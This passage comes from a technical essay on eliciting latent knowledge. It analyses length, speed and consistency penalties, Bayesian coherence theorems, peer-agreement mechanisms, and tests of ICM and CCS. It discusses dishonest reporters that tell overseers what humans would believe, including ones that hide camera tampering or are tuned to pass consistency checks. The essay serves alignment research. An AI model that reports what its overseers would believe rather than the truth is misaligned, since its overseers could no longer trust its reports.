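| 14 cells | 1,176 bits | 1,200 bits |
| 50 cells | 15,000 bits | 1,200 bits |

The last row assumes that the translator has to list every cell, but a pattern can have a much shorter description. "The smallest pattern that moves diagonally" describes the five-cell object in a few words, although finding it takes a search. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar way to shorten the translator. The reporter specifies only that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and an optimization finds the part of the predictor's state that fits. But "whatever makes people believe there is a diamond" may also fit that description.

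For neural networks, their pseudocode penalizes the squared length of the reporter's weight vector instead of counting bits, though they doubt that this is the most realistic choice. A linear probe needs a shorter weight vector to read a larger feature. If the probe has to reach a score of 3, as in the earlier calculation, the penalty is 9 for a truth feature of size 1 and 6.25 for a rival of size 1.2. Preferring simple linear reporters therefore means preferring large features, as with PCA and CCS. A predictor trained on human writing may already represent human opinion as a large feature, and the simulator could then read that feature directly, without containing a model of people.

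The translator depends on many details of the predictor, so knowing the translator can shorten the description of the predictor and offset some of the translator's own length. A comment on the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) gives the example of a predictor that takes 1,000 bits to describe. If a reporter gives consistent answers with only eight possible predictors, then once we know the reporter, 3 more bits are enough to specify the predictor, which saves 997 bits.

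Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a simulator that stores a copy of the predictor and answers nonsensically when paired with any other. The copy costs it 1,000 bits. If $K_T$ and $K_S$ are the lengths of the translator and the plain simulator, the translator still wins in this example if

$$K_T + 3 < K_S + 1{,}000$$

So the credit offsets a difference in length only up to about the length of the predictor's own description. That description can be short even for an enormous predictor, if the same simple laws apply to every atom. But the predictor also has to describe the world's starting state, including the people in it, so Christiano and colleagues say the question is not completely settled.

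### Penalizing computation time

The simulator has to infer what happened from the video, whereas the translator reuses what the predictor has already inferred. A penalty on computation time should therefore favor the translator, unless looking up the answer is slow. Suppose the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables and the translator has to read 1% of them to find the diamond. That takes $10^{11}$ steps, so a simulator that needs $10^9$ steps to imitate a person is faster.

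The translator would regain its advantage if the training questions required inferences that are hard for the simulator but that the predictor has already made. Questions that are too hard for the predictor don't help, because the translator then has no answer to look up. For example, the predictor can't decrypt an encrypted message shown in the video. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that someone will find suitable questions of intermediate difficulty, and they consider this approach more hopeful than a penalty on length.

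One could also penalize the reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it uses. If the predictor works forward in time, the translator can answer once the predictor has determined where the diamond is, whereas the simulator seems unable to answer until the predictor has also computed the rest of the video.

But sometimes what people will believe is settled before the facts are. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether they will be right. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe so. This reporter is faster than the translator, and it fails in exactly the cases the translator was supposed to catch.

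### Adding consistency checks

The simulator treats each situation separately, so comparing its answers across situations might expose it. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, some action sequences repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this often corrupts the camera, so for these sequences it assigns a 49% probability to tampering and 1% to a successful defense of the diamond. People notice the memory accesses but not their significance, and would assign 1% to each event.

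Either event makes the diamond look safe, so it looks safe in about half of these cases. A person who sees a safe diamond considers the two explanations equally likely and hardly ever believes both. Averaged over all the cases, the reporters give these probabilities:

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the events were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
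| Simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6% |

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for the simulator's probability of both events, but that is a share of only the cases in which the diamond looks safe. The simulator makes the two events look like alternatives, even though nothing in the vault connects them. A check that penalizes this correlation favors the translator.

We can now state when length and consistency together favor the truth. Let $F_T$ and $F_S$ be the number of checks that the translator and the simulator fail, and let $\lambda$ be the penalty in bits for each failure. If training minimizes $K + \lambda F$, the translator wins exactly when

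$$K_T - K_S < \lambda\,(F_S - F_T)$$

The translator is preferred over the simulator only if its extra length is less than the penalty weight times the number of extra checks the simulator fails. If the translator is 1,000 bits longer and passes every check while the simulator fails 200, any weight above 5 bits per failure is enough. If the simulator also passes every check, no weight is enough. If the translator fails more checks than the simulator because people's expectations about the world are wrong, a larger weight increases the simulator's advantage.

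Fixing the weight in advance also causes a problem. With 200 checks, the right side can't exceed $200\lambda$, but the left side can be arbitrarily large in Christiano and colleagues' scenarios. So for any fixed weight and number of checks, we can imagine a predictor so unlike us that the simulator scores better even if it fails every check.

### Must an imperfect simulator fail?

A simulator could correct its suspicious correlations before answering. This would require finding where people's probabilities differ from the predictor's, and running the predictor many times to find those differences would be slow. Christiano and colleagues suggest the reporter could instead use a model of intermediate size. If the human model has $N$ variables and the predictor has $10^{12}N$, a model with $2N$ variables might detect many human errors with almost no additional computation.

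In the Alignment Research Center's contest thread, a commenter objected that the intermediate model would lack most of the predictor's knowledge. It might cover the trick with the memory but not a more exotic way to hack the camera. The corrected simulator would then fail checks that involve the exotic hack, while the translator would pass them, so the translator should score better at some penalty weight.

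The respondent replied that the corrected simulator would fail only slightly more checks than the translator, and would make up for this by being faster and simpler. The commenter asked why doubling the size of the human model should fix most of the discrepancies with a model a trillion times as large. The respondent answered that a vague guess about how the probabilities differ is enough to remove most of a correlation, and that the largest correlations probably arise where even the intermediate model disagrees with people.

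Adding invented numbers for a corrected simulator to the earlier example shows what is at stake:

| Reporter | Extra length | Failed checks | Total at $\lambda = 6$ | Total at $\lambda = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulator | 0 bits | 200 | 1,200 | 10,000 |
| Corrected simulator | 300 bits | 20 | 420 | 1,300 |
| Translator | 1,000 bits | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A weight of 6 is enough for the translator to beat the plain simulator, but it needs a weight above 35 to beat the corrected one. The commenter is right that a large enough weight favors the translator if the translator passes every check, each of its rivals fails at least one, and we can bound the translator's extra length. The respondent similarly proposed comparing reporters on consistency first and using the other penalties only to break ties.

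The respondent's more serious worry was that people are systematically wrong about some correlations. A corrected simulator could then look *more* consistent than the truth, and no weight would help. The commenter asked whether any counterexample would remain if the translator always had the lowest possible inconsistency. The respondent suspected that one could be found but didn't have one, and said that a check that guaranteed this would be exciting. So the disagreement is about whether anyone can design checks that the truth always passes and no simpler falsehood does.

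### A reporter that picks a plausible world

The contest produced 197 proposals. Some used the fact that the simulator gives the same answers whenever the video and actions are the same, even if the diamond is safe in one case and stolen in the other. The translator's answers differ between the two cases, so one could reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's state.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose a person who watched the video would think there is a 90% chance that the diamond is safe and a 10% chance that a thief has replaced it with a fake. The reporter scrambles the predictor's state into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.1, it answers every question as if the theft had happened. Otherwise, it answers as if the diamond were safe.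 Its answers vary with the state but have nothing to do with where the diamond is. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor's state, this reporter is also much simpler than one that translates.

The reporter picks a whole world, so its answers about the diamond, the thief and the camera never contradict one another. It therefore passes every test of logical consistency within a single situation, as any possible world's labeling does. It also gives the same answer whenever someone repeats a question. But it should fail the check on tampering and safety, because it picks each kind of world as often as a person would expect that kind to occur, and so reproduces the simulator's correlations.

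Other proposals rewarded the reporter if a second model could use its answers to reconstruct the predictor's state. Answers based on a scrambled seed are nearly useless for this. To do well, a dishonest reporter would have to encode information about the state in a plausible story, using details it can choose freely because nobody can check them, such as what is on the dark side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to such proposals because it considered it a substantial extra assumption that enough of these details would remain after the obvious ones were excluded.

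Another prize went to Sam Marks for requiring answers to change gradually. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until the movement fits between two frames. The translator reports a theft every time, but the simulator abruptly switches to "safe" on the last attempt, when the camera misses the movement. This check needs a measure of how similar two situations are. Distance between the predictor's states may not work, because a predictor that stores its conclusions as sentences can reverse a fact with only a small change to its state, by inserting the word "not".

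### Measuring the lengths and the failures

The inequality is trivial to prove, but it doesn't determine the values of $K$ and $F$ in any real model. The claims about those values come from constructed scenarios. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so their scenarios show at most that a penalty isn't guaranteed to work, not that it usually fails. Some of the scenarios are also incomplete. Christiano and colleagues describe the strategy for correcting correlations as a rough sketch that someone would still have to write out and test, and they call their argument that a dishonest reporter can easily pass consistency checks "very far from watertight".

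An experiment could estimate the lengths in a setting where we know the truth, such as a network trained to predict the Game of Life from partial observations. We would train two reporters on the same activations, one to give the true answers and the other to give the answers an observer would give, even when the observer is fooled. We could estimate each reporter's length by having it predict its labels one at a time, training it on each label after it predicts it, and adding up the bits of surprise beyond what its final error rate accounts for. The total would be small for a reporter that is simple for the network to learn.

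The next step would be to repeat this with increasingly large predictors. If $K_T - K_S$ grows with the size of the predictor, the scenarios describe a real trend. If it stays level or falls, a length penalty has a better chance of working than they suggest. The experiment should include both predictors that have learned to predict the observer's answers and predictors that haven't, because the simulator may be much shorter for those that have.

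We could use the same reporters to find $F_T$ and $F_S$, and then the smallest weight that favors the translator over this simulator. But the translator has to beat every dishonest reporter, including corrected simulators that nobody thought to train. So researchers would also have to search for short reporters that pass the checks and still give wrong answers in the situations that fool the observer. Finding one would refute the claim that the chosen penalty favors the truth in that setting, but a failed search would only be evidence for it.

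## When agreement is evidence of truth

A dishonest reporter can pass consistency checks because a single process produces all of its answers, so they fit together whether or not they are true. But when two witnesses who have never spoken to each other tell the same story, the best explanation is often that the story is true. Probability theory gives exact conditions under which this inference works.

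### Two sources and ten answers

Suppose a question has ten possible answers, all equally likely beforehand. Two sources each give the right answer 40% of the time and otherwise give each of the nine wrong answers equally often. If they are independent, both are right with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$, and both give the same wrong answer with probability $0.6^2/9 = 0.04$. So when they agree, the shared answer is right with probability $0.16/0.20 = 80\%$, even though each source is usually wrong.

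This table shows what happens if the second source sometimes copies the first, or if the sources are less accurate.

| Accuracy of each source | How often the second copies the first | Both right | Same wrong answer | Shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | never | 0.160 | 0.040 | 80% |
| 40% | 10% of the time | 0.184 | 0.096 | 66% |
| 40% | half the time | 0.280 | 0.320 | 47% |
| 40% | always | 0.400 | 0.600 | 40% |
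| 10% | never | 0.010 | 0.090 | 10% |
| 5% | never | 0.003 | 0.100 | 2% |

When sources copy each other, they agree more often, but their agreement is less informative. In the fifth row, each source is no better than a random guess, so agreement leaves the probability at its starting value of 10%. If the sources do worse than guessing, agreement is evidence *against* the shared answer.

Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers, and each source is right 40% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. Each additional independent source that agrees multiplies the odds of the shared answer by $0.4/(0.6/9) = 6$, so three agreeing sources make it 96% likely. Agreement is less informative for true/false labels, because there is only one wrong label and two mistaken sources always agree. If true and false are equally likely beforehand, two independent sources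 that are each right 60% of the time make a shared label only 69% likely.

### The two conditions

Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, defines both conditions for sources that may report on different things. For example, Helen reports ($E_1$) that Robert has a gun ($A_1$), and Peter reports ($E_2$) that Robert is a professional criminal ($A_2$).

The reports are independent if each depends only on the claim it is about. Once we know whether Robert has a gun, neither Peter's report nor the truth about Robert's profession changes the probability of Helen's report. Writing $a_1$ and $a_2$ for either truth value of the two claims, we get

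$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid a_1, a_2) = P(E_1 \mid a_1)\,P(E_2 \mid a_2)$$

The reports can still be correlated under this condition. If Peter is somewhat reliable, his report makes it more likely that Robert is a criminal, which makes it more likely that Robert has a gun and that Helen will say so. The condition excludes only the correlation that remains once we fix the facts.

The other condition is individual credibility. Each report must raise the probability of its claim without making it certain:

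$$1 > P(A_i \mid E_i) > P(A_i)$$

Olsson proves that independent reports without credibility are worthless even in combination. If a report leaves the probability of its claim unchanged, the source is equally likely to make it whether the claim is true or false. Given independence, the two reports together then have the same probability, $P(E_1)P(E_2)$, in all four combinations of truth values. Evidence that is equally likely in every case can't favor any of them, so $P(A_1, A_2 \mid E_1, E_2) = P(A_1, A_2)$, however well the two stories fit together. (The proof assumes that all four combinations are possible.)

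Under the two definitions above, this result shows that C. I. Lewis was right in a dispute with Laurence BonJour that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Lewis held in 1946 that agreement among independent witnesses can make a story nearly certain, but only if each witness has some initial credibility. BonJour replied in 1985 that independence is enough, because a sufficiently striking agreement leaves truth as the only explanation.

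The proof requires independence. Suppose one source picks one of the ten answers at random. If that answer is right, the other source repeats it. If it is wrong, the other source picks at random among the eight remaining wrong answers. Each source alone is right 10% of the time, no better than chance, but when they agree, they are always right. However, the second source can only behave this way if it has access to the right answer.

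Michael Huemer gave an early version of the proof in 1997 and later changed his mind about what it shows. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he points out that his objection needed conditional independence as a further assumption. He has proposed other conditions, under which the second report is more probable if $A$ is true than if it is false, given the first report, and a first report that the second source fails to confirm leaves $A$ as probable as before. From these we can derive

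$$P(A) = P(A \mid E_1, \neg E_2) < P(A \mid E_1) < P(A \mid E_1, E_2)$$

Agreement raises the probability of $A$, but so does the first report alone. The new conditions therefore do not provide a case in which individually worthless reports jointly raise that probability.

William Roche offers another defense, reading BonJour as requiring only that a single report leave its claim with a probability of 50%. In the example with ten answers, one such report would raise the probability from 10% to 50%, and two that agree would raise it to 90%. On this reading BonJour is right, but he no longer disagrees with Lewis.

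### Whether more coherence means more probability

So far, we have asked whether agreement raises the probability of a claim. A search for the most coherent labeling also requires more coherent sets of claims to be more likely to be true than less coherent ones. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that they often aren't.

In their example, which Olsson retells, a detective has good evidence that Mr. Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. Then she learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding this belief makes the set of beliefs much more coherent but less probable, because the larger set is true only if all the old beliefs and the new one are true, and the old beliefs don't imply the new one.

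In *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, Merricks (1995) replies that we should consider the probability of each belief separately. The larger set is more likely to contain an error, but a particular belief in it can be more probable given that the twin exists. Similarly, a labeling can become more accurate while the probability that every label is correct falls.

A different reply is that Klein and Warfield compare the wrong probabilities. The detective acquired a new belief, and the fact that she came to hold it is itself evidence. Olsson therefore asks how probable the claims are *given* that someone believes or reports them. By this standard, a larger set can be more probable than a smaller one. In the example with ten answers, a single report is right with probability 40%, but two matching reports are both right with probability 80%.

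To test the general claim, we need a measure of coherence. Tomoji Shogenji proposed

$$C(A_1, \dots, A_n) = \frac{P(A_1, \dots, A_n)}{P(A_1) \cdots P(A_n)}$$

Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information that was higher for honest solutions than for deceptive ones in Qiu and colleagues' experiment. Olsson (2001) gives a short counterexample in *Why Coherence Is Not Truth Conducive*. Two tautologies have $C = 1$, while two equivalent claims that each have probability 1/10 have $C = 0.1/0.01 = 10$. The equivalent claims are more coherent, but the tautologies are certain to be true. Conditioning on someone's believing the claims doesn't remove the counterexample, because nothing is more probable than a tautology.

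Shogenji answered that we should compare only sets with the same product of separate probabilities, which is the denominator of his measure. The more coherent set is then always more probable, because only the numerator differs. Olsson objects that the denominator is part of the measure, so holding it fixed is not like holding an outside influence fixed. Holding it fixed also secures the result only for the claims' prior probabilities, not for their probabilities given that someone believes them.

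Shogenji's restriction would also rule out the comparison in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, because the honest and deceptive solutions differed in their separate probabilities.

Another natural measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Its problem is that it equals 1 whenever the reports are identical, however many there are. Suppose that in one case two people report that a die landed on one, and in another 99 people report this and a hundredth says it landed on one or two. The measure is 1 in the first case and $\frac{1/6}{1/3} = 0.5$ in the second, but if the witnesses are equally reliable, the reports in the second case are far more convincing.

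### The impossibility results

One could keep looking for a better measure. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that no measure of the usual kind can work, even if the sources are independent and credible. In their model, each of $n$ sources reports one claim. Given whether its own claim is true, a report is independent of all the other claims and reports. All sources are equally reliable, in the sense that

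$$x = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim false})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim true})}$$

is the same for each and lies strictly between 0 and 1. Their measure of reliability is $r = 1 - x$. If $a_i$ is the prior probability that exactly $i$ of the claims are false, then

$$P(\text{all claims true} \mid \text{all reports}) = \frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x^2 + \dots + a_n x^n}$$

We can check this on the two sources with ten answers. Both reports make the same claim, so $a_0 = 0.1$, $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 0.9$. With $x = 1/6$, the formula gives $0.1/(0.1 + 0.025) = 80\%$, as before.

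They show that four principles cannot all hold:

- Coherence applies to sets of claims of any size.
- It depends only on the joint probability distribution of the claims.
- It ranks all sets, so that for any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other.
- A more coherent set deserves more confidence, other things being equal.

"Other things" include the reliability of the sources and the prior probability $a_0$ that all the claims are true. The proof consists of two sets of three claims with the same $a_0$:

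| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | Confidence at $r = 0.9$ | Confidence at $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
| Second set | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

A ranking that counts the first set as at least as coherent as the second fails for reliable sources, and one that counts the second as at least as coherent as the first fails for unreliable sources. Reliable sources rarely make two mistakes at once, so the cases with one false claim matter most, and the first set has more of those. With unreliable sources, the cases with several false claims matter more. For sets of two claims, the problem disappears if we hold both reliability and $a_0$ fixed.

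Olsson later proved a logically unrelated impossibility theorem, for just two independent sources that make the *same* report. Each source either knows the truth, with probability $\rho$, or guesses. A guessing source makes the report with probability $h$, which is also the prior probability that the report is true. Since $\rho$ is above zero, each source is individually credible. Writing $s = \rho/(1-\rho)$, the odds that the report is true are

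$$\frac{(h + s)^2}{h(1-h)}$$

If the sources know the truth 10% of the time ($\rho = 0.1$), an answer they agree on is 60% likely to be true when the question has two equally likely answers ($h = 0.5$) and 33% likely when it has ten ($h = 0.1$). If they know the truth 60% of the time, the figures are 94% and 97%, so the order reverses. The order changes at $\rho = 1/3$, where both figures are 80%. A coherence measure depends only on $h$, so if it ranks one kind of agreement above the other, it is wrong for some value of $\rho$. The same reversal occurs between any two priors up to one half, and between a prior above one half and a small enough one. A measure that is never wrong must therefore give all such agreements the same value.

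Both theorems require the ranking to hold for every level of reliability, with a particular choice of what stays fixed. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that Bovens and Hartmann's choice is not clearly the right one, and that other plausible choices avoid their result. Bovens and Hartmann themselves give up the idea that a single number can rank all sets. They describe a set's coherence by a list of numbers, and confidence then depends on that list and the reliability of the sources.

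The theorems don't directly refute coherence objectives, because they compare sets of claims about different subjects, whereas a search for labels compares labelings of the same items. But a score for labelings still has to weigh coherence against the reports, and the right weight depends on how reliable the reports are. Suppose the prior makes labeling $y$ ten times as probable as $y'$, but $y$ contradicts one more report than $y'$ does. If the reports are independent, concern true/false questions and are 80% accurate, each report changes the odds by a factor of $0.8/0.2 = 4$, so $y$ is still more probable. At 95% accuracy the factor is 19, so $y'$ is more probable.

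### Paying sources to agree

Economists have studied a related problem, in which the sources want a reward and choose what to report. An output-agreement scheme rewards two people according to how closely their reports match, without checking either report. The ESP Game, for example, showed two players the same image and gave them points when they typed the same word. It collected labels for over a hundred million images.

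Waggoner and Chen (2013) prove in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that no scheme whose payments depend only on the reports can make truthful answers strictly better than untruthful ones for every way in which knowledge might be distributed among the players. Suppose one player is an expert and the others know nothing that would change their reports. Whatever report pays the expert best in one situation then pays equally well in all the others, so she gains nothing by using her knowledge.

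Output agreement can elicit common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. For any question that has a single correct answer given someone's information, there is an output-agreement scheme with an equilibrium in which both players give the answer that their common knowledge supports, and either would do worse by deviating alone.

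But this is only one equilibrium, and players may not reach it. In one of Waggoner and Chen's examples, there are three possible situations:

| Situation | Prior | Right answer | What player 1 knows | What player 2 knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | it is 1 | it is 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 35% | No | it is 2 or 3 | it is 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 25% | No | it is 2 or 3 | it is 3 |

Suppose player 2 plans to give the answer she thinks most likely, which is "Yes" in situations 1 and 2 and "No" in situation 3. When player 1 knows that the situation is 2 or 3, he is sure that the right answer is "No". But situation 2 is more likely, and player 2 will say "Yes" in it, so he is more likely to match her by saying "Yes". He therefore always says "Yes", and so player 2 should too. Both players then say "Yes" even in situation 3, where they both know that the answer is "No".

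Output agreement also can't distinguish the truth from a consistent relabeling of it. The payment depends only on the distance $d(a_1, a_2)$ between the two reports. Let $\pi$ be any way of exchanging answers that preserves distances, so that

$$d(\pi(a_1), \pi(a_2)) = d(a_1, a_2)$$

If both players replace each answer $a$ by $\pi(a)$, every payment stays the same. What a player could gain by deviating is also unchanged, so if the truthful reports are an equilibrium, the relabeled ones are too. When only exact matches pay, every permutation preserves distances, so a question with ten answers has $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ relabelings that earn as much as the truth. A yes/no question has two, one that keeps the answers as they are and one that swaps them. The players can see the question, so they can also relabel each one differently, such as by telling the truth about geography and reversing every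 answer about history. With $n$ yes/no questions, that gives $2^n$ schemes with equal pay, the same as the number of labelings with equal CCS loss in Farquhar and colleagues' theorems.

Some strategies score higher than honest answering. On questions with ten possible answers, two honest players who are each right 40% of the time match only 20% of the time, while two players who always give the first answer match every time. Labeling every statement true has the same advantage under mutual predictability. Waggoner and Chen show that schemes with a finite set of possible reports always have an equilibrium in which nobody uses any information. They mention two common remedies, making the truthful equilibrium the obvious one to coordinate on and checking a small share of the answers.

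Other schemes require stronger assumptions. Peer prediction uses one player's report to forecast the other's and rewards the first player for the forecast's accuracy, which makes truthful reporting an equilibrium. However, the designer must already know the joint probabilities of what the players observe. For language models, this would mean knowing how often their errors coincide, and measuring that requires questions with known answers.

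### When one model produces all the labels

The theorems require answers to be independent given the *truth*. Repeated answers from a language model can fail this condition completely, even though separate runs on the same prompt are independent draws from the model's distribution over answers.

Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same popular misconception the other 60%. Two answers that agree are right with probability $0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) = 31\%$. Three that agree are right with probability 23%, and ten with probability 2%. If we don't know which wrong answer is the misconception, seeing one wrong answer makes the same answer much more likely in the next sample, so the errors are dependent given the truth. With more samples, we can determine more precisely which answer the model prefers, but the answer it prefers is the misconception.

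Independence is more plausible for random slips. If a model sometimes drops a digit in long multiplications, a slip in one problem may barely change the chance of a slip in the next. Labels for *different* but related questions can then support one another, as Helen's and Peter's reports did. For this to work, the model should label each item in a separate run, and the chance of each label should depend only on the truth of its own item.

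Several things break the independence condition. One wrong book in the training data can cause errors about every battle it describes. A probe that has found popular opinion instead of truth is wrong about every popular misconception. Methods that put labels in the prompt, such as ICM, violate independence by design, because each label depends partly on the others. Agreement among the labels at the end of the search is therefore much weaker evidence of truth than the same agreement among labels from separate runs.

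Using several models or separate prompts removes some of these connections. Separate prompts prevent one answer from influencing the next, but the answers still come from the same weights. Models from different developers don't share weights, but they may still share training text and its misconceptions.

We can look for shared errors on questions with known answers by counting how often both sources give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In the example with ten answers, independent errors coincide in one of nine cases (11%). If the second source copies the first half the time, they coincide in 67%. For true/false labels, two wrong answers always coincide, so we would instead compare how often both sources are wrong with the product of their error rates.

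Without known answers, the rate of agreement can't show whether agreement is evidence of truth. Two independent sources that are each right 40% of the time agree on 20% of the questions. Two sources that only guess also agree on 20% if one copies the other one time in nine. An answer they agree on is 80% likely to be correct in the first case but only 10% likely in the second. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that when three or more labeling models train one linear student model, unlabeled data determine everything needed to choose the best mix of labels except one common number, which an anchor can fix. The proof assumes that each labeling model's errors are uncorrelated with what the student learns from the others, which unlabeled data cannot verify.

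Even if agreement predicts truth on questions with known answers, it may not do so on harder questions. Suppose two sources are each right 70% of the time on easy questions and 10% of the time on hard ones. Each question has ten possible answers, and within each group the sources err independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong answers. If half the questions are easy, each source is right 40% of the time overall, and 83% of the answers they agree on are right. That figure is 98% for the easy questions but 10% for the hard ones, which is no better than guessing at random. People can usually check the easy questions, so they would measure the 98% and might wrongly trust agreement just as much on the hard ones.

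## Whether truth still wins when the assumed conditions fail

Measuring accuracy requires known answers, so most tests of coherence objectives use questions that people can check. Good results on these questions don't show how a method behaves when a condition for its success fails. Researchers have therefore started to build datasets that have known answers but deliberately violate these conditions.

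### ICM on ordinary benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three benchmarks: solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and pairs of chatbot responses (Alpaca). They also tested it on pairs of blog posts, where the model has to tell which post a man wrote. They used Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. ICM labeled a training set for each task, with 2,048 to 2,560 items for the three benchmarks. The model then learned from these labels, through examples in its prompt or further training (fine-tuning), and labeled new items.

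| Task | Reference labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Blog posts | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not reported |

The reference labels are trusted except on Alpaca, where each comes from a single annotator. On the other tasks, ICM came within about one percentage point of trusted labels. The blog posts are the most interesting case because five annotators were right only 60% of the time, so a method that merely reproduced human judgment would have done much worse than ICM. But nothing in the prompt indicated what the annotators thought, so this was a weak test of whether truth wins over human judgment.

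In another test, Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted trusted labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. The models did substantially better with ICM's labels, probably because those labels fit the models' understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors are systematic rather than random, and a labeling with systematic errors can be more predictable than the true one. ICM may therefore have found labelings that score higher than the true one, even where its accuracy was high.

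They also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a faster variant of ICM to train the reward model that rated its answers. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on math and code. When both reward models were trained on 5,000 pairs, the one with human labels was more accurate on average. It reached 66% accuracy on two difficult test sets, where most of the other reward models were close to guessing.

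Wen and colleagues tested ICM without its consistency check, but they did not test it with the check and without mutual predictability. CCS is the closest to that test, but it uses activations rather than predictions, so its lower accuracy could have several causes.

"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" tested ICM on a task designed to be impossible, and ICM did no better than chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and the prompt asked only which poem was better. The intended rule, that the poem mentioning the sun is better, is logically consistent and short. But ICM can recover a rule only if the rule also has high probability under the model's prior, and nothing in the prompt made this one likely.

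It's unclear whether the score or the search failed on the poems. A 70-billion-parameter model prompted with a hundred examples labeled by the sun rule could probably guess the rule and predict the remaining labels. The sun labeling might then have high mutual predictability, but a search that starts from eight random labels would be unlikely to find it.

### How much coherence contributes

In a January 2026 post, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to find out which parts of ICM matter by comparing it with simpler methods that never compute mutual predictability. One method puts a few randomly labeled examples into the prompt. Another, bootstrapping, has the model label some items, uses them as prompt examples for labeling others, and repeats the process. They also combined bootstrapping with enforced consistency, which marks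 the highest-scoring answer as true and every answer that contradicts it as false.

The table shows how much of the gap each method closed between an untrained model without examples and a model with trusted labels. The ranges cover different datasets.

| Method | Labels used as examples in the prompt | Labels used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the prompt | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

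Coherence can't explain the first row, because random labels have none. The examples probably help by showing the model what the task is and which words to answer with. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy to within one point of the accuracy with trusted examples. On GSM8K, four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points to 61%, compared with 68% for 16 trusted examples. So coherence could account for at most about 7 of the 17 points that trusted examples add on GSM8K.

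Some of the original gap also came from formatting. Wen and colleagues' prompts ended in a space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number rather than a word. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt had no examples and more when it had random ones.

The rest of the gain came mostly from bootstrapping and consistency. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on the model's first answers after making them consistent worked almost as well as fine-tuning on trusted labels. This result gives consistency a larger role than Wen and colleagues gave it. Mutual predictability may still help, because bootstrapping predicts new labels from existing ones and so may raise it indirectly. But explicitly maximizing it seems unnecessary on these datasets.

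The consistency check on TruthfulQA also used the true labels. Wen and colleagues describe the rule as forbidding two different answers from both being True. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule that Wen and colleagues actually applied requires two answers to the same question to have the same label exactly when their *true* labels are the same. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the rule forces them to have the same label. If the model confidently labels one of them False, the rule makes it label the other three correctly too.

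The rule uses relations from the answer key to turn each question into one connected group, which has two possible labelings under the earlier count. ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA is therefore not a fully unsupervised result. The leak probably explains only part of that score, since removing the check made the results only moderately worse.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code, even though Wen and colleagues confirmed the settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 items. On the blog posts, it rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Without trusted labels, nobody could have known when to stop the search. Shrivastava and colleagues report only accuracy, so we can't tell whether the score kept rising as accuracy fell, which would mean that the objective scored the worse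 labels higher.

The simple methods also did poorly on larger training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from roughly 2,000 items to 30,000, fine-tuning on trusted labels improved by about 10 points. The unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to 50–55% within two passes over the data. Generating the labels once, instead of updating them during training, prevented this collapse, so the collapse seems to come from the model repeatedly training on its own latest answers. They did not test ICM at this size.

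### When another feature is more salient than truth

All of these datasets are roughly balanced, every item has an objective answer, and no other feature is more salient than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets that each lack one of these properties. They tested the following methods on Llama 3.1 models:

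- prompts without examples, with randomly labeled examples and with bootstrapped examples
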